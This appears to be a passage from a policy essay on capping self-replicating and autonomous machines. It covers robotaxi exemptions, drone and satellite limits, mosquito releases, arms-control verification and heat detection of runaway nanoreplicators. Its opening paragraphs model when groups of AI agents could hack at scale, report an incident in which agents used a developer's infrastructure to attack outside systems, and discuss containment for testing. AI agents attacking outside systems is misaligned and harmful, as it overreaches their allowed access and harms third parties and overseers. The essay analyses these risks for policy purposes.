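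A cap could therefore keep each group of cooperating agents well below the threshold. But the threshold would fall as models improved. If a single agent's chance of success rose from 5% to 7%, the threshold would drop from 223 agents to 27. These figures are only an illustration, and Crawley and Tanaka do not offer their model as a precise prediction. Their model favours growth by assuming, for instance, that agents never run short of computers to take over and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one.

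Crawley and Tanaka propose finding the threshold through "population pacing", in which developers run gradually larger groups of agents in a controlled environment and measure how their hacking ability changes with group size. Tests on a few agents could not show this. But in the July incident, agents used OpenAI's own infrastructure to organise attacks on outside systems. A developer using this method would therefore need containment that still works when the group is large enough to cross the threshold.

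## Numerical caps already imposed on autonomous machines

Governments already limit the number of some autonomous machines, including driverless cars, delivery robots and satellites. None of these machines can copy itself, and the limits mostly apply to companies that want to operate legally. The closest thing to a cap on replicators is a permit to release engineered mosquitoes.

### The US limit on cars without steering wheels

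The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for cars in the United States and explains that a manufacturer generally may not sell or deploy a car that breaks any of them. Many of the standards assume a human driver, so a company that wants to build a car without a steering wheel needs an exemption. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 49*, limits most exemptions to 2,500 vehicles sold in the country "in any 12-month period".

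In July 2026 NHTSA exempted a robotaxi made by Amazon-owned Zoox from parts of eight standards, effective from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, this was the first such exemption for a passenger vehicle with no manual controls. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years. Its whole fleet at the time was 105 vehicles (Carrier Management, 2026), about 4% of the first year's allowance.

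An exemption limits each company to making 2,500 vehicles a year, but it does not limit how many can be in use. Vehicles made under an exemption remain subject to its terms for life, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, but the time limit applies only to making them. A two-year exemption therefore allows a fleet of 5,000. If NHTSA kept renewing it and each vehicle lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 12,500. There is no industry-wide limit, so ten companies with exemptions could add 25,000 vehicles a year.

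An exemption can also outlast its time limit. If a manufacturer submits a complete renewal application at least 60 days before the exemption expires, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides. If the decision took a year, the exemption would allow another 2,500 vehicles.

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes these exemptions as a way to sell a limited number of non-compliant vehicles, mainly to test new technology. A small fleet limits the harm from a fault that every vehicle shares. In July 2026, for example, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because their software might not detect heavy smoke.

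The statute contains no explanation for the figure of 2,500, but a much lower cap would make testing very slow. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its robotaxis have no higher a death rate, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. If each vehicle drives 50,000 miles a year, 2,500 vehicles would take two years to cover that distance and 105 vehicles would take almost 48. Less serious crashes would provide evidence sooner, but a regulator who plans to lift a cap once the machines are shown to be safe has to allow enough of them to test their safety.

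### How NHTSA counts and enforces

Before applying for an exemption, a manufacturer has to meet NHTSA's rules on vehicle identification numbers, which require every vehicle to have its own number. PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §30113* notes that each exempt vehicle must also carry a permanent label naming the rules NHTSA has waived. Zoox has to publish maps of where its vehicles operate and send monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations.

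NHTSA still relies heavily on what Zoox declares. But Zoox would find it hard to profit from undeclared robotaxis, because robotaxis earn money only by carrying strangers on public streets.

A vehicle outside the exemption falls under the general ban on non-compliant vehicles. NHTSA can also modify, suspend or revoke Zoox's authorisation to operate. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, a "kill switch" condition lets NHTSA order all the vehicles to stop if it finds an imminent safety risk. Anyone who knowingly submits false information in an application faces civil and criminal penalties.

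Zoox had previously operated under a stricter limit. NHTSA investigated the company's claims that its vehicles met all the standards, and in August 2025 allowed it to demonstrate the vehicles on condition that it removed or covered those claims. Zoox could not charge fares. It also needed separate permission for each additional vehicle, even one of the same model, so a single unapproved vehicle was enough to show a breach, as with a ban.

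The limit of 2,500 does not cover most robotaxis now on American roads. According to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*, Zoox needs the exemption because its vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, while market leader Waymo's current fleet does not need one. A company can therefore avoid the federal limit by keeping manual controls in its driverless vehicles.

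### Robotaxi caps in cities

California capped a robotaxi fleet at short notice in August 2023. After a robotaxi run by Cruise collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its driverless fleet. The press reported the new limits as 50 cars by day and 150 at night. The limits applied to cars in operation, so Cruise could keep the rest parked.

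Cruise agreed to the request, knowing that the department could withdraw its permit. In October, after another Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the department withdrew the permit, which reduced the limit to zero. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Washington, DC, considered a more detailed cap in November 2026. A revised bill by Councilmember Charles Allen would have allowed 200 robotaxis per operator and 800 citywide. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, estimated that charging, cleaning and maintenance might keep a third or more of a fleet out of service at any time. A company with 200 cars would have about 130 on the road. If the cap had counted only cars on the road, that company could have owned about 300.

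The bill would also have charged operators $750 per vehicle and 7.5 cents per mile. The per-vehicle charge would give a company a reason to declare fewer cars than it has. The per-mile charge could help expose this, because a company that declared 100 cars but reported enough mileage for 200 would look suspicious. A company might under-report both cars and mileage, but inspectors could compare its figures with trip records and odometers.

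Another provision would have let the city set a ratio of remote operators to vehicles. At one operator per ten vehicles, a company with 12 operators on shift could run at most 120 vehicles. Such a rule would again limit fleet size by the number of staff, a limit that autonomy removes, and inspectors could easily check compliance against staff records.

Allen wanted to regulate robotaxis before they arrived. In Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*, he said that cities had made a mistake by letting Uber and Lyft in without rules, and that he hoped to prevent problems including congestion. Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* reported that the committee voted the bill down on 12 November. Members who opposed it said they did not want to rush. Existing law allows companies to test autonomous cars in the city only with a human safety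 driver at the wheel, so the cap on driverless cars remains zero.

Denver cannot cap the number of driverless cars on its streets because Colorado law prevents cities from regulating autonomous vehicles, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. Waymo was running 60 cars there in November 2026 under a state permit that classed them as "luxury limousines". The city cannot revoke the permit or require data from the company, though police will be able to send citations to the cars' owner.

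### Delivery robots, drones and satellites

In December 2017, San Francisco's supervisors capped delivery robots at three per company and nine in the whole city because they were worried about crowded pavements and pedestrian safety. Companies needed a permit, and a person had to stay near each robot, so the robots were easy to count.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, proposed fleet limits in August 2025 for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Under the simpler of two kinds of approval in its draft rule, Part 108, a delivery company could have up to 100 drones active at once, and a company that sprays crops or surveys land could have up to 25. A company could exceed these limits if it obtained a certificate and accepted closer oversight, so the proposal does not cap fleet size outright.

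Drone registrations in the United States are a poor measure of how many drones there are. A hobbyist registers once and can mark every drone she owns with the same number, and drones of 250 grams or less flown only for recreation need no registration. Most registered drones must also broadcast their identity and position by radio to nearby receivers, under a remote identification rule that the FAA has enforced since 2024. An inspector would need a network of receivers to count the drones over a city, and would still miss drones in storage and those whose owners had disabled the transmitter.

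Satellites are much easier to count, because radar can track them and their orbits are predictable. In December 2022 the US communications regulator allowed SpaceX to launch 7,500 of the nearly 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites it had requested, citing concerns including debris and radio interference. The regulator allowed another 7,500 in January 2026. SpaceX has a strong reason to comply, since its satellites can't earn money in the United States without permission to use radio frequencies there.

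### Limits on releasing mosquitoes

Regulators have also limited the release of engineered organisms, the closest living equivalent of these machines. In 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency allowed the company Oxitec to release engineered mosquitoes in Florida, with a reported limit of 750 million over two years, to test whether they could reduce the population of a species that spreads disease. Oxitec released males with a gene that kills their female offspring. Male offspring survive and can pass the gene on, but it becomes rarer with each generation.

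The permit limited releases and did not limit the number of carriers alive at one time. Suppose that each carrier leaves an average of R carriers in the next generation. If R is below one, the total number of carriers that ever live is

total carriers = number released ÷ (1 − R)

Releasing 750 million mosquitoes would lead to 1.5 billion carriers in all if R is 0.5, and 7.5 billion if R is 0.9. If R is one or more, the formula no longer applies and a limit on releases does not limit the total. The permit therefore restricted the population only because the gene was designed to die out. Similarly, a limit on first machines works only if their generation counters work.

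Oxitec could count mosquitoes before releasing them. Afterwards, inspectors could only estimate their number from the sample caught in traps, using a fluorescent marker to distinguish carriers from wild mosquitoes. The agency could stop further releases by withdrawing Oxitec's permit, but this would not remove the mosquitoes already released. The agency later extended the trials and raised the limit.

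### What nanobots and covert operators lack

These caps work best when inspectors can see the machines, identify the operator and withdraw its licence, and when the operator has something to lose. The table compares a robotaxi company with two cases where caps are harder to enforce.

| Condition | Robotaxi company | Replicating nanobots on the loose | Covert drone builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible machines | Yes | No | Only in use |
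| Identifiable operator | Yes | The maker, if the machines carry a mark | No |
| Licence to withdraw | Yes | Has no effect on machines already loose | None |
| Something to lose | The business | Nothing for the machines, perhaps a business for the maker | No lawful business |

A lawful manufacturer of medical nanobots would still meet three of the conditions. It would have a name, a licence and customers, and inspectors could count its output at the factory. The number of nanobots in use could not exceed that count unless they could copy themselves.

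A covert builder may use machines that are easy to see, such as ordinary drones, but does not appear on any register and has no licence for a regulator to revoke. Police could still arrest the builder, but they would first have to identify him or her. The threat to withdraw a permit worked on Cruise because the company wanted to keep carrying passengers in California, but it would have no effect on someone who planned to use a swarm once.

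NHTSA's power to stop Zoox's fleet likewise depends on cooperation from Zoox, which has people who can receive the order and a reason to obey it. Loose nanobots would respond to a stop order only if they had a working receiver, and a covert builder would leave the receiver out.

### Do caps give way to commercial pressure?

The satellite and mosquito limits rose at the companies' request, but commercial pressure did not end every cap. The state replaced the Cruise cap with a suspension. In Washington, business leaders supported the bill and labour unions fought it, and the cap failed because councilmembers thought the whole plan was too hasty.

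None of the repeated attempts to raise the limit of 2,500 has succeeded. The House passed a bill in 2017 that would have raised it in stages to 100,000, but the bill never became law. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, introduced in February 2026, would have raised it to 90,000 and allowed exemptions of up to five years, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. If the 90,000 applied to each year, as the present limit does, one exemption could have covered 450,000 vehicles instead of the present 5,000. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* reports that the committee passed the act without any major provisions on autonomous vehicles. By August, Baker Donelson judged that efforts in Congress had stalled.

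The bill would also have treated a complete application as approved if NHTSA made no decision within a year. The Washington bill had a similar rule for missed deadlines. Companies have a fair complaint about delays, and NHTSA acknowledged in 2025 that critics were right about exemptions taking years. But automatic approval is a dangerous default for replicators, because an understaffed regulator could authorise them by missing a deadline.

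The federal limit could also become irrelevant even if no one raises it. NHTSA is revising the standards that assume a human driver, and says that exemptions for individual vehicles may no longer be necessary once it finishes. A car without a steering wheel could then meet every standard, and its manufacturer could build any number. The SELF DRIVE Act, a separate bill, would have a similar effect by allowing manufacturers to remove manual controls, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the bill advanced by 12 votes to 11.

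FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* reports that the SELF DRIVE Act would let the transport secretary limit the number of test vehicles in each jurisdiction. The act would also stop states and cities from prohibiting automated driving systems "in whole or in part". A company could argue that a city's cap is a partial prohibition.

A temporary limit on robotaxis restricts harm while people find out whether they are safe, so it makes sense to lift it if they prove to be. Years of safe operation would be weaker evidence for lifting a cap on replicators, because the main danger is a rare failure that could multiply, even after many years without incident. Lawmakers could make such a cap harder to raise by requiring a new law, as Allen's revised bill would have done. His first bill let the city's transport department raise the cap by regulation. Lawmakers would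 also have to protect the definition of the machines the cap covers, or a regulator could exempt machines by reclassifying them without changing the number.

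## Checking a declared number between rival states

No authority can enforce a cap on states the way a city can by withdrawing a robotaxi company's permit, so countries that agree on a cap have to check one another. Each declares how many weapons it has, and the others look for evidence that the declaration is false. This is called verification, and negotiators developed its methods for missiles and tanks, which are large, expensive and slow to build.

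Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. Some of these still work. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that states regularly respect the bans on dumdum bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But those are bans, which others can check without counting anything.

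### How New START counted missiles

The most thorough recent system for checking a number belonged to New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect on 5 February 2011. It set three ceilings for each side:

- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.

The third ceiling also covered spare launchers and bombers, which a cap on machines in operation would miss, but the treaty did not limit stored warheads.

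Under New START's counting rules, a bomber counted as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. For missiles, the two sides counted the warheads on board. The previous treaty, START I, assigned a fixed number to each type of missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that inspectors therefore relied heavily on data from test flights to check START I. A fixed number per type is easier to verify than the real load, but it may include warheads that a missile is not carrying.

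The two sides then used several methods together:

1. They exchanged full data on their forces twice a year and notified each other of changes in between.
2. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, which inspectors could compare with the data.
3. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, so that American satellites could watch for it.
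4. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones.
5. Neither side was allowed to interfere with the other's satellites.

These methods were much stronger together. To hide an extra mobile missile, Russia would have had to get it out of the factory unnoticed, avoid satellite detection, and keep it away from every base inspectors might visit. An inspector who found it could have seen that its identifier was missing from the data. The Union of Concerned Scientists judged that the system could detect any "militarily significant" breach, a lower standard than detecting every extra missile.

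At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts uncovered its front end so the inspectors could count the warheads. If 5% of missiles carried more warheads than declared, and inspectors examined ten randomly chosen missiles a year, they would have about a 40% chance of finding a false declaration in the first year and about a 92% chance over five years. The two sides did not use their full inspection quotas. The United States made 14 inspections in the treaty's second year and Russia made 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

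Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In the data exchange of September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the ceiling. It suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data, while promising to keep to the limits. The United States then withheld its own data. Each side could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. By early 2025, the US government thought that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead ceiling at times during 2024.

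The treaty was to last ten years, and in 2021 the two sides extended it by the maximum of five, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the ceilings for another year if the United States did too. President Trump called for a new treaty instead, and the two largest nuclear arsenals no longer had an agreed limit.

### Ceilings on tanks and artillery

Missiles number in the hundreds, so the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, is a better precedent for equipment that factories make in bulk. It gave NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact equal ceilings on equipment located between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains.

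| Equipment | Ceiling for each alliance |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

States declared where their equipment was, accepted inspections and destroyed more than 50,000 pieces to get below the ceilings.

The Soviet Union exploited the boundaries of the treaty from the start. Before signing, it moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the ceilings did not apply. It also transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and claimed that their equipment no longer counted. The other parties objected, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1991 to count it.

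Some vehicles that the treaty did not cap closely resembled ones that it did. The physicist Jürgen Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, notes that the treaty had separate rules for these "look-alikes", such as vehicles that shared a chassis with an armoured personnel carrier but could not carry an infantry squad. He also points out that the treaty's definitions did not mention crews, so a robot tank would have counted as a tank. But a tank had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres. A lighter robot with a smaller electromagnetic gun could have escaped the definition, as could a walking combat robot the size of a person.

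The treaty ended for political reasons, not because tanks were hard to count. It balanced the forces of two alliances, but one of them, the Warsaw Pact, dissolved in 1991. A 1999 revision would have set ceilings for each country, but NATO members refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended theirs.

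### How many items to check

Inspectors can rarely examine everything on a list. Suppose a state declares N items and has falsified d of them, for example by listing armed drones as unarmed scouts. If inspectors choose n items at random, each false item has a chance of n/N of being in the sample. The chance of missing all of them is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d. If b is the chance of missing them all that inspectors are willing to accept, they need

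n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

If 100 of 10,000 items are false, inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one by checking about 295, which slightly overstates the number needed. If only one is false, they would have to check 9,500 for the same chance.

| False items | Checks needed among 10,000 | Checks needed among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 950,000 |
| 10 | 2,589 | 258,866 |
| 100 | 295 | 29,513 |
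| 1,000 | 30 | 2,991 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 300 |

If the false share is 1%, about 300 checks are enough for either list. But 1% of a million is 10,000 weapons, which might be enough for a major attack. To be equally sure of detecting 100 false items in either list, inspectors need a hundred times as many checks for the longer list as for the shorter one. With replicators, one false item could be enough for a disaster, so inspectors would have to check nearly every item on the list.

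The formula assumes that an inspector recognises every false item she examines. If she recognises only half of them, the number of checks needed doubles, to about 590 in the first example. Checking all 10,000 items would then give at most a 50% chance of finding a single false one. The inspectors must also choose their sample after the state has fixed its declaration, and the state must not be able to swap items once it knows their choice.

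Sampling tests only what a state has declared. If it declares 10,000 drones and hides 5,000 more in a mine, inspectors could examine every declared drone and find nothing wrong. Unique identifiers help only if someone finds a hidden drone and sees that its number is not on the list.

### Counting drones by the million

In November 2025 the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, estimated that Ukraine and Russia were each making about four million drones a year. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year, and he wanted it to acquire at least a million over the next two or three years. Most of these drones have remote operators, and many destroy themselves when they hit a target. The figures are officials' unaudited estimates.

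Four million drones a year is about 11,000 a day. With data exchanged every six months, as under New START, either country could add two million drones between declarations. The countries could exchange daily totals and serial numbers electronically, but inspectors could not trace each drone from the factory to a base as they did with missiles. Many drones come from small workshops, so inspectors could not monitor production at a single factory gate.

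Stocks are also hard to judge because drones do not last long in a war. If a drone survives an average of 30 days after leaving the factory, a country that makes four million a year has about 330,000 in stock. If the fighting stopped and the factories kept working, the stock would double in about a month. A country that had easily stayed under a ceiling during the war could then exceed it within weeks of a ceasefire, unless the agreement also limited production.

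Inspectors could not rely on a scarce component either. Altmann and Suter (2023), in *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles*, describe a 2.2-gram controller board with enough computing power for sensing and steering. Hobbyists buy similar boards very cheaply, and mobile phones have led to smaller cameras and satellite navigation receivers. The chip register that might help to limit large AI models would not cover these parts. Altmann and Suter also warn that people can convert commercial and hobby drones to carry weapons, so a count of military drones would leave out some drones that could be armed.

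A cap on autonomous weapons alone would be harder still to verify. The same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, depending on its software. Gubrud and Altmann write that switching between the two could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Armed forces would be very unlikely to let rivals inspect their control software, and could load another version as soon as the inspectors left. An inspector's chance of recognising a false item in the sampling formula is therefore close to zero, and no number of checks can compensate.

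Altmann's 2005 proposal avoided the problem by regulating vehicles instead of their software. He recommended banning all reusable armed vehicles without a crew, including remotely controlled ones, because an army could deploy those in large numbers and secretly make them autonomous later. Inspectors would look for gun mounts, bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. A cap on all armed drones, however controlled, would have the same advantage, but states would have to limit weapons they already depend on. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann conceded that the roughly 40 countries that then had armed drones would not give them up soon.

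### Checking human control after an attack

Since nobody can confirm in advance that a drone will not attack by itself, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards whether a person had ordered each attack. They would ban autonomous attacks, with narrow exceptions such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and allow remotely controlled weapons. The scheme works as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands given, the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
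2. A computer turns the record into a short code called a hash. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores the hash with the time of the command. A second box on the weapon logs when it fired.
4. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure link.
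5. Months later, when the record is no longer of military use to an enemy, the organisation can ask for it and check that it matches the hash.

If the weapon fired before the operator's command, inspectors could tell from the times that the command did not cause the attack. They could choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones. Altmann's suspicious signs include reactions too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. By the same sampling formula, if 1% of 10,000 recorded attacks were autonomous and the records revealed it, inspectors would need to check about 295 records for a 95% chance of finding one.

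The proposal is clever because a state would not have to reveal its software or its tactics during a war. But a matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the hash was made, not that the record was accurate to begin with. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study possible methods of cheating and test the equipment.

Even an honest record may not settle who made the decision. If the drone's software finds a target and recommends an attack, and the operator approves it within a second, the video would show the operator pressing a button but not whether they had judged the target themselves. Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent this by requiring the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. Inspectors could look for approvals that came too quickly, but they would have to argue about how much thought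 is enough.

Drones that destroy themselves are another difficulty, since inspectors can't collect a box from the wreckage. Altmann suggests sending the drone's data to the control station just before impact. That requires a working radio link. If an enemy jams it, the evidence is lost and the drone's owner has a reason to let it finish the attack alone. Altmann expects the extra equipment to cost little compared with the weapons. This seems right for large armed aircraft, but less certain for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

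Gubrud and Altmann also argue that states would struggle to hide the large-scale testing that effective autonomous weapons need. However, a country at war can test its software during ordinary attacks. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they conclude that inspections, national intelligence and the risk of exposure would make cheating unattractive. They are more cautious in their 2013 paper, where they judge the measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at non-strategic military targets, but accept that weapons of strategic importance may need stronger measures. A request for records several months later would do little to deter a state that expects to win a war with one surprise attack.

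Gubrud and Altmann's scheme checks how states use weapons and does not limit how many they have. But it would require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the international organisation. A cap could use the same register, though the register would have the same weakness as any other declaration.

### Limits on small military robots

Altmann's 2005 study went further for small robots, because armies could use them in very large numbers and hide them easily. He proposed a general ban on mobile robots below a size limit between 20 and 50 centimetres. It would cover civilian and military robots on land, in water and in the air, whether or not they were armed or autonomous. Inspectors would need to judge only whether a machine was mobile and how big it was. They would carry portable microscopes in case someone built robots smaller than a millimetre.

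He allowed exceptions where a larger robot could not do the job. Robots for exploring collapsed buildings or other planets could be small, but states would limit their number. Robots for surgery or for inspecting narrow pipes would have restricted abilities instead. He also suggested limiting the number of larger unarmed military robots according to their function, because an owner might replace a gripper with a gun.

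Altmann wanted existing bans to cover weapons of molecular size. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers substances that harm living things by "chemical action", which might not include a nanobot that damages cells mechanically. He proposed that the parties agree to treat any harmful action by an agent smaller than a cell as chemical. He also wanted the Biological Weapons Convention to cover artificial devices that can enter the body, though he noted that it had no verification system.

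The civilian part of his proposal now looks hard to revive. In 2005 he could describe small robots as new systems that states could still prevent, but shops now sell large numbers of camera drones shorter than 50 centimetres. Altmann and Suter's later proposals concern armed systems. In May 2021 their database of drones up to two metres across contained 152 types, of which 24 could carry weapons, none of them smaller than 20 centimetres. They would prefer to ban armed drones below two metres, but recognise that this would require states to give up weapons already in service. As a fallback, they propose banning only those below 20 centimetres, or below ten if states will not accept that.

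Those fallback limits would stop insect-sized weapons without affecting most of the drones that armies now use. Altmann and Suter therefore also recommend numerical limits on small armed drones, with different categories for wing type and for size or payload. For swarms, they suggest limiting the number of drones together with their size, weapons, range and means of transport to the target, perhaps by combining several of these into a score. They leave the numbers to further research, including how many small drones should count as one large one. They consider the prospects for a new European treaty on conventional forces poor for now.

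Altmann himself raised a more basic objection in 2005. Controlling very small weapons requires inspections so thorough that they could expose the secrets on which armed forces depend. He concluded that states might have to choose between controlling such weapons and relying on their own armies for security. He hoped that they would gradually strengthen international law and institutions rather than rely on their armies, which would be a far larger change than agreeing on a number.

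### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Their main result by 2019 was eleven non-binding principles.

A group of government experts then spent three years on a more detailed text. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. According to another, Turkey was willing to join only on the understanding that the report's conclusions created no new legal obligations.

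An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would limit the quantity of some lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). States would not manufacture or stockpile systems that could not be used in compliance with the laws of war. They could keep some for training and for developing countermeasures, but "only in the minimum quantity necessary", and would have to destroy them afterwards. The provision gives no figure for that minimum, and it does not limit how many lawful systems a state could own.

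A treaty can set a numerical limit on an exception of this kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows each state to hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, for purposes such as medicine and research into protection. Inspectors can check a state's declared stock against that figure. Under a limit such as "the minimum quantity necessary", each state could argue for its own figure.

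The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of that year. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

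The parties agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the experts may recommend making it a binding protocol. The UN disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted that it gave no clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The agreement leaves the content to the experts, so a state could still propose a numerical limit.

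Reuters reports that some observers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997 and avoided the consensus rule, but the United States and Russia never joined the treaty. A cap on autonomous weapons agreed this way could leave out some of the countries that have the most of them.

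## Finding machines that nobody has declared

An inspector can check a list of declared machines by sampling it, but sampling won't reveal a machine the owner left off it. Finding that machine requires other evidence, such as heat, a chemical change, an unusual purchase or a tip from an employee. Freitas studied the physical traces of free-living replicators in his 2000 paper on ecophagy and relied mainly on heat.

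### The heat of replication

Replicators that feed on living matter have to break it down and rebuild it as machinery, which releases heat. Freitas assumed 100 megajoules for each kilogram built, about five times the heat from burning a kilogram of wood. He took the figure from Drexler, who had estimated it for methods that make no special effort to save energy. For a growing population,

heat output = mass of replicators × heat per kilogram built ÷ replication time

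Fast replicators run hotter than slow ones. Heat eventually limits their growth, because a large enough population would boil or burn its own food. From then on, each doubling has to take twice as long as the one before to keep the temperature steady. Freitas calculated the shortest time the last doubling could take for several levels of global warming. The heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as its last doubling.

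| Warming allowed | Last doubling | Whole heat-limited phase |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | just over 3 years |
| 19°C | 4 months | 7 to 8 months |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 3 weeks |

Freitas thought climatologists would immediately detect warming of about 4°C. His abstract gives about 20 months for replicators to consume the biosphere while keeping warming within that limit, but this covers only the last doubling. The whole process would take nearly twice as long by his figures.

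Replicators could stay cooler by growing more slowly. Freitas estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year to outpace regrowth. At 0.4%, they would give off about 6 × 10^13 watts, less than 1% of the heat needed for a 4°C rise, and would take centuries to consume the biomass. He accepted that thermometers alone could miss such a population, and recommended also searching for the machines directly.

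### A threshold on the seabed

The paper's most specific threshold concerns "gray plankton", replicators that would feed on methane deposits under the sea before moving onto land. Freitas reasoned as follows:

1. Existing instruments could clearly pick out an unnatural temperature change of 1°C across 100 metres of water near the seabed.
2. Water conducts heat poorly, so 0.005 watts per square metre would be enough to cause that change.
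3. Over the whole seabed, this comes to about 2 × 10^12 watts.
4. Replicators with a replication time of 1,000 seconds would give off that much heat once they weighed about 20 million kilograms in total.

By then they would have used less than a billionth of the carbon available to them in the ocean, so Freitas regarded this as early detection, but it is late when measured in doublings. At 3 × 10^−15 kilograms each, there would be about 7 × 10^21 machines, and a single machine could reach that number in some 72 doublings, or 20 hours. If the population went on to consume life on land and warmed the planet by 19°C, heat would not begin to slow its growth until about 14 doublings, or four hours, after the threshold. The machines would by then weigh about 500 million tonnes, and the remaining dozen or so doublings would take months.

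These figures are rough. The second step assumes still water. On that assumption, the heat that already flows out of the Earth, which Freitas puts at 0.05 watts per square metre, would warm the bottom 100 metres of the ocean by 10°C. Currents prevent this, so the real threshold is probably much higher. Even a tenfold error would delay detection by only about three doublings, which take less than an hour.

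Freitas also defines replication time inconsistently. In his basic growth equation, the population grows 2.7-fold in one replication time, but in his heat calculation it doubles. If the population doubles in every replication time, as in the figures above, it gives off about 30% less heat than he calculated and reaches the threshold half a doubling time later.

The 20-hour figure also excludes travel time. Freitas calculated that replicators drifting on the wind from one release site would need about 30 days to cover the globe. Releasing them from a million evenly spaced sites would cut this to 40 minutes, so a deliberate release could spread much faster than an accidental one.

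### Why heat cannot enforce a cap

Heat can reveal a runaway population, but a cap would have to work when there are far fewer machines. The table is for the same machines, which replicate every 1,000 seconds.

| Machines replicating | Total mass | Heat output | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 nanograms | 0.3 microwatts | nothing noticeable |
| 1 billion | 3 milligrams | 0.3 watts | a weak torch |
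| 10^12 | 3 grams | 300 watts | three people at rest |
| 10^15 | 3 kilograms | 300 kilowatts | a crowd of 3,000 |
| 7 × 10^21 | 20,000 tonnes | 2 × 10^12 watts | a sixth of human energy use in 1998 |

The response-margin formula allows about 10^12 machines if they double once a day. If all of them began to copy themselves, they would together give off about 3.5 watts of heat. No satellite could distinguish that from other heat sources, such as kettles and campfires, and machines in storage give off no heat.

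A sensor a thousand times more sensitive would detect the population only ten doublings sooner, which is less than three hours at 1,000 seconds per doubling. To detect a billion of these machines instead of 7 × 10^21, a worldwide system would have to be almost seven trillion times more sensitive.

### The critics of 2000

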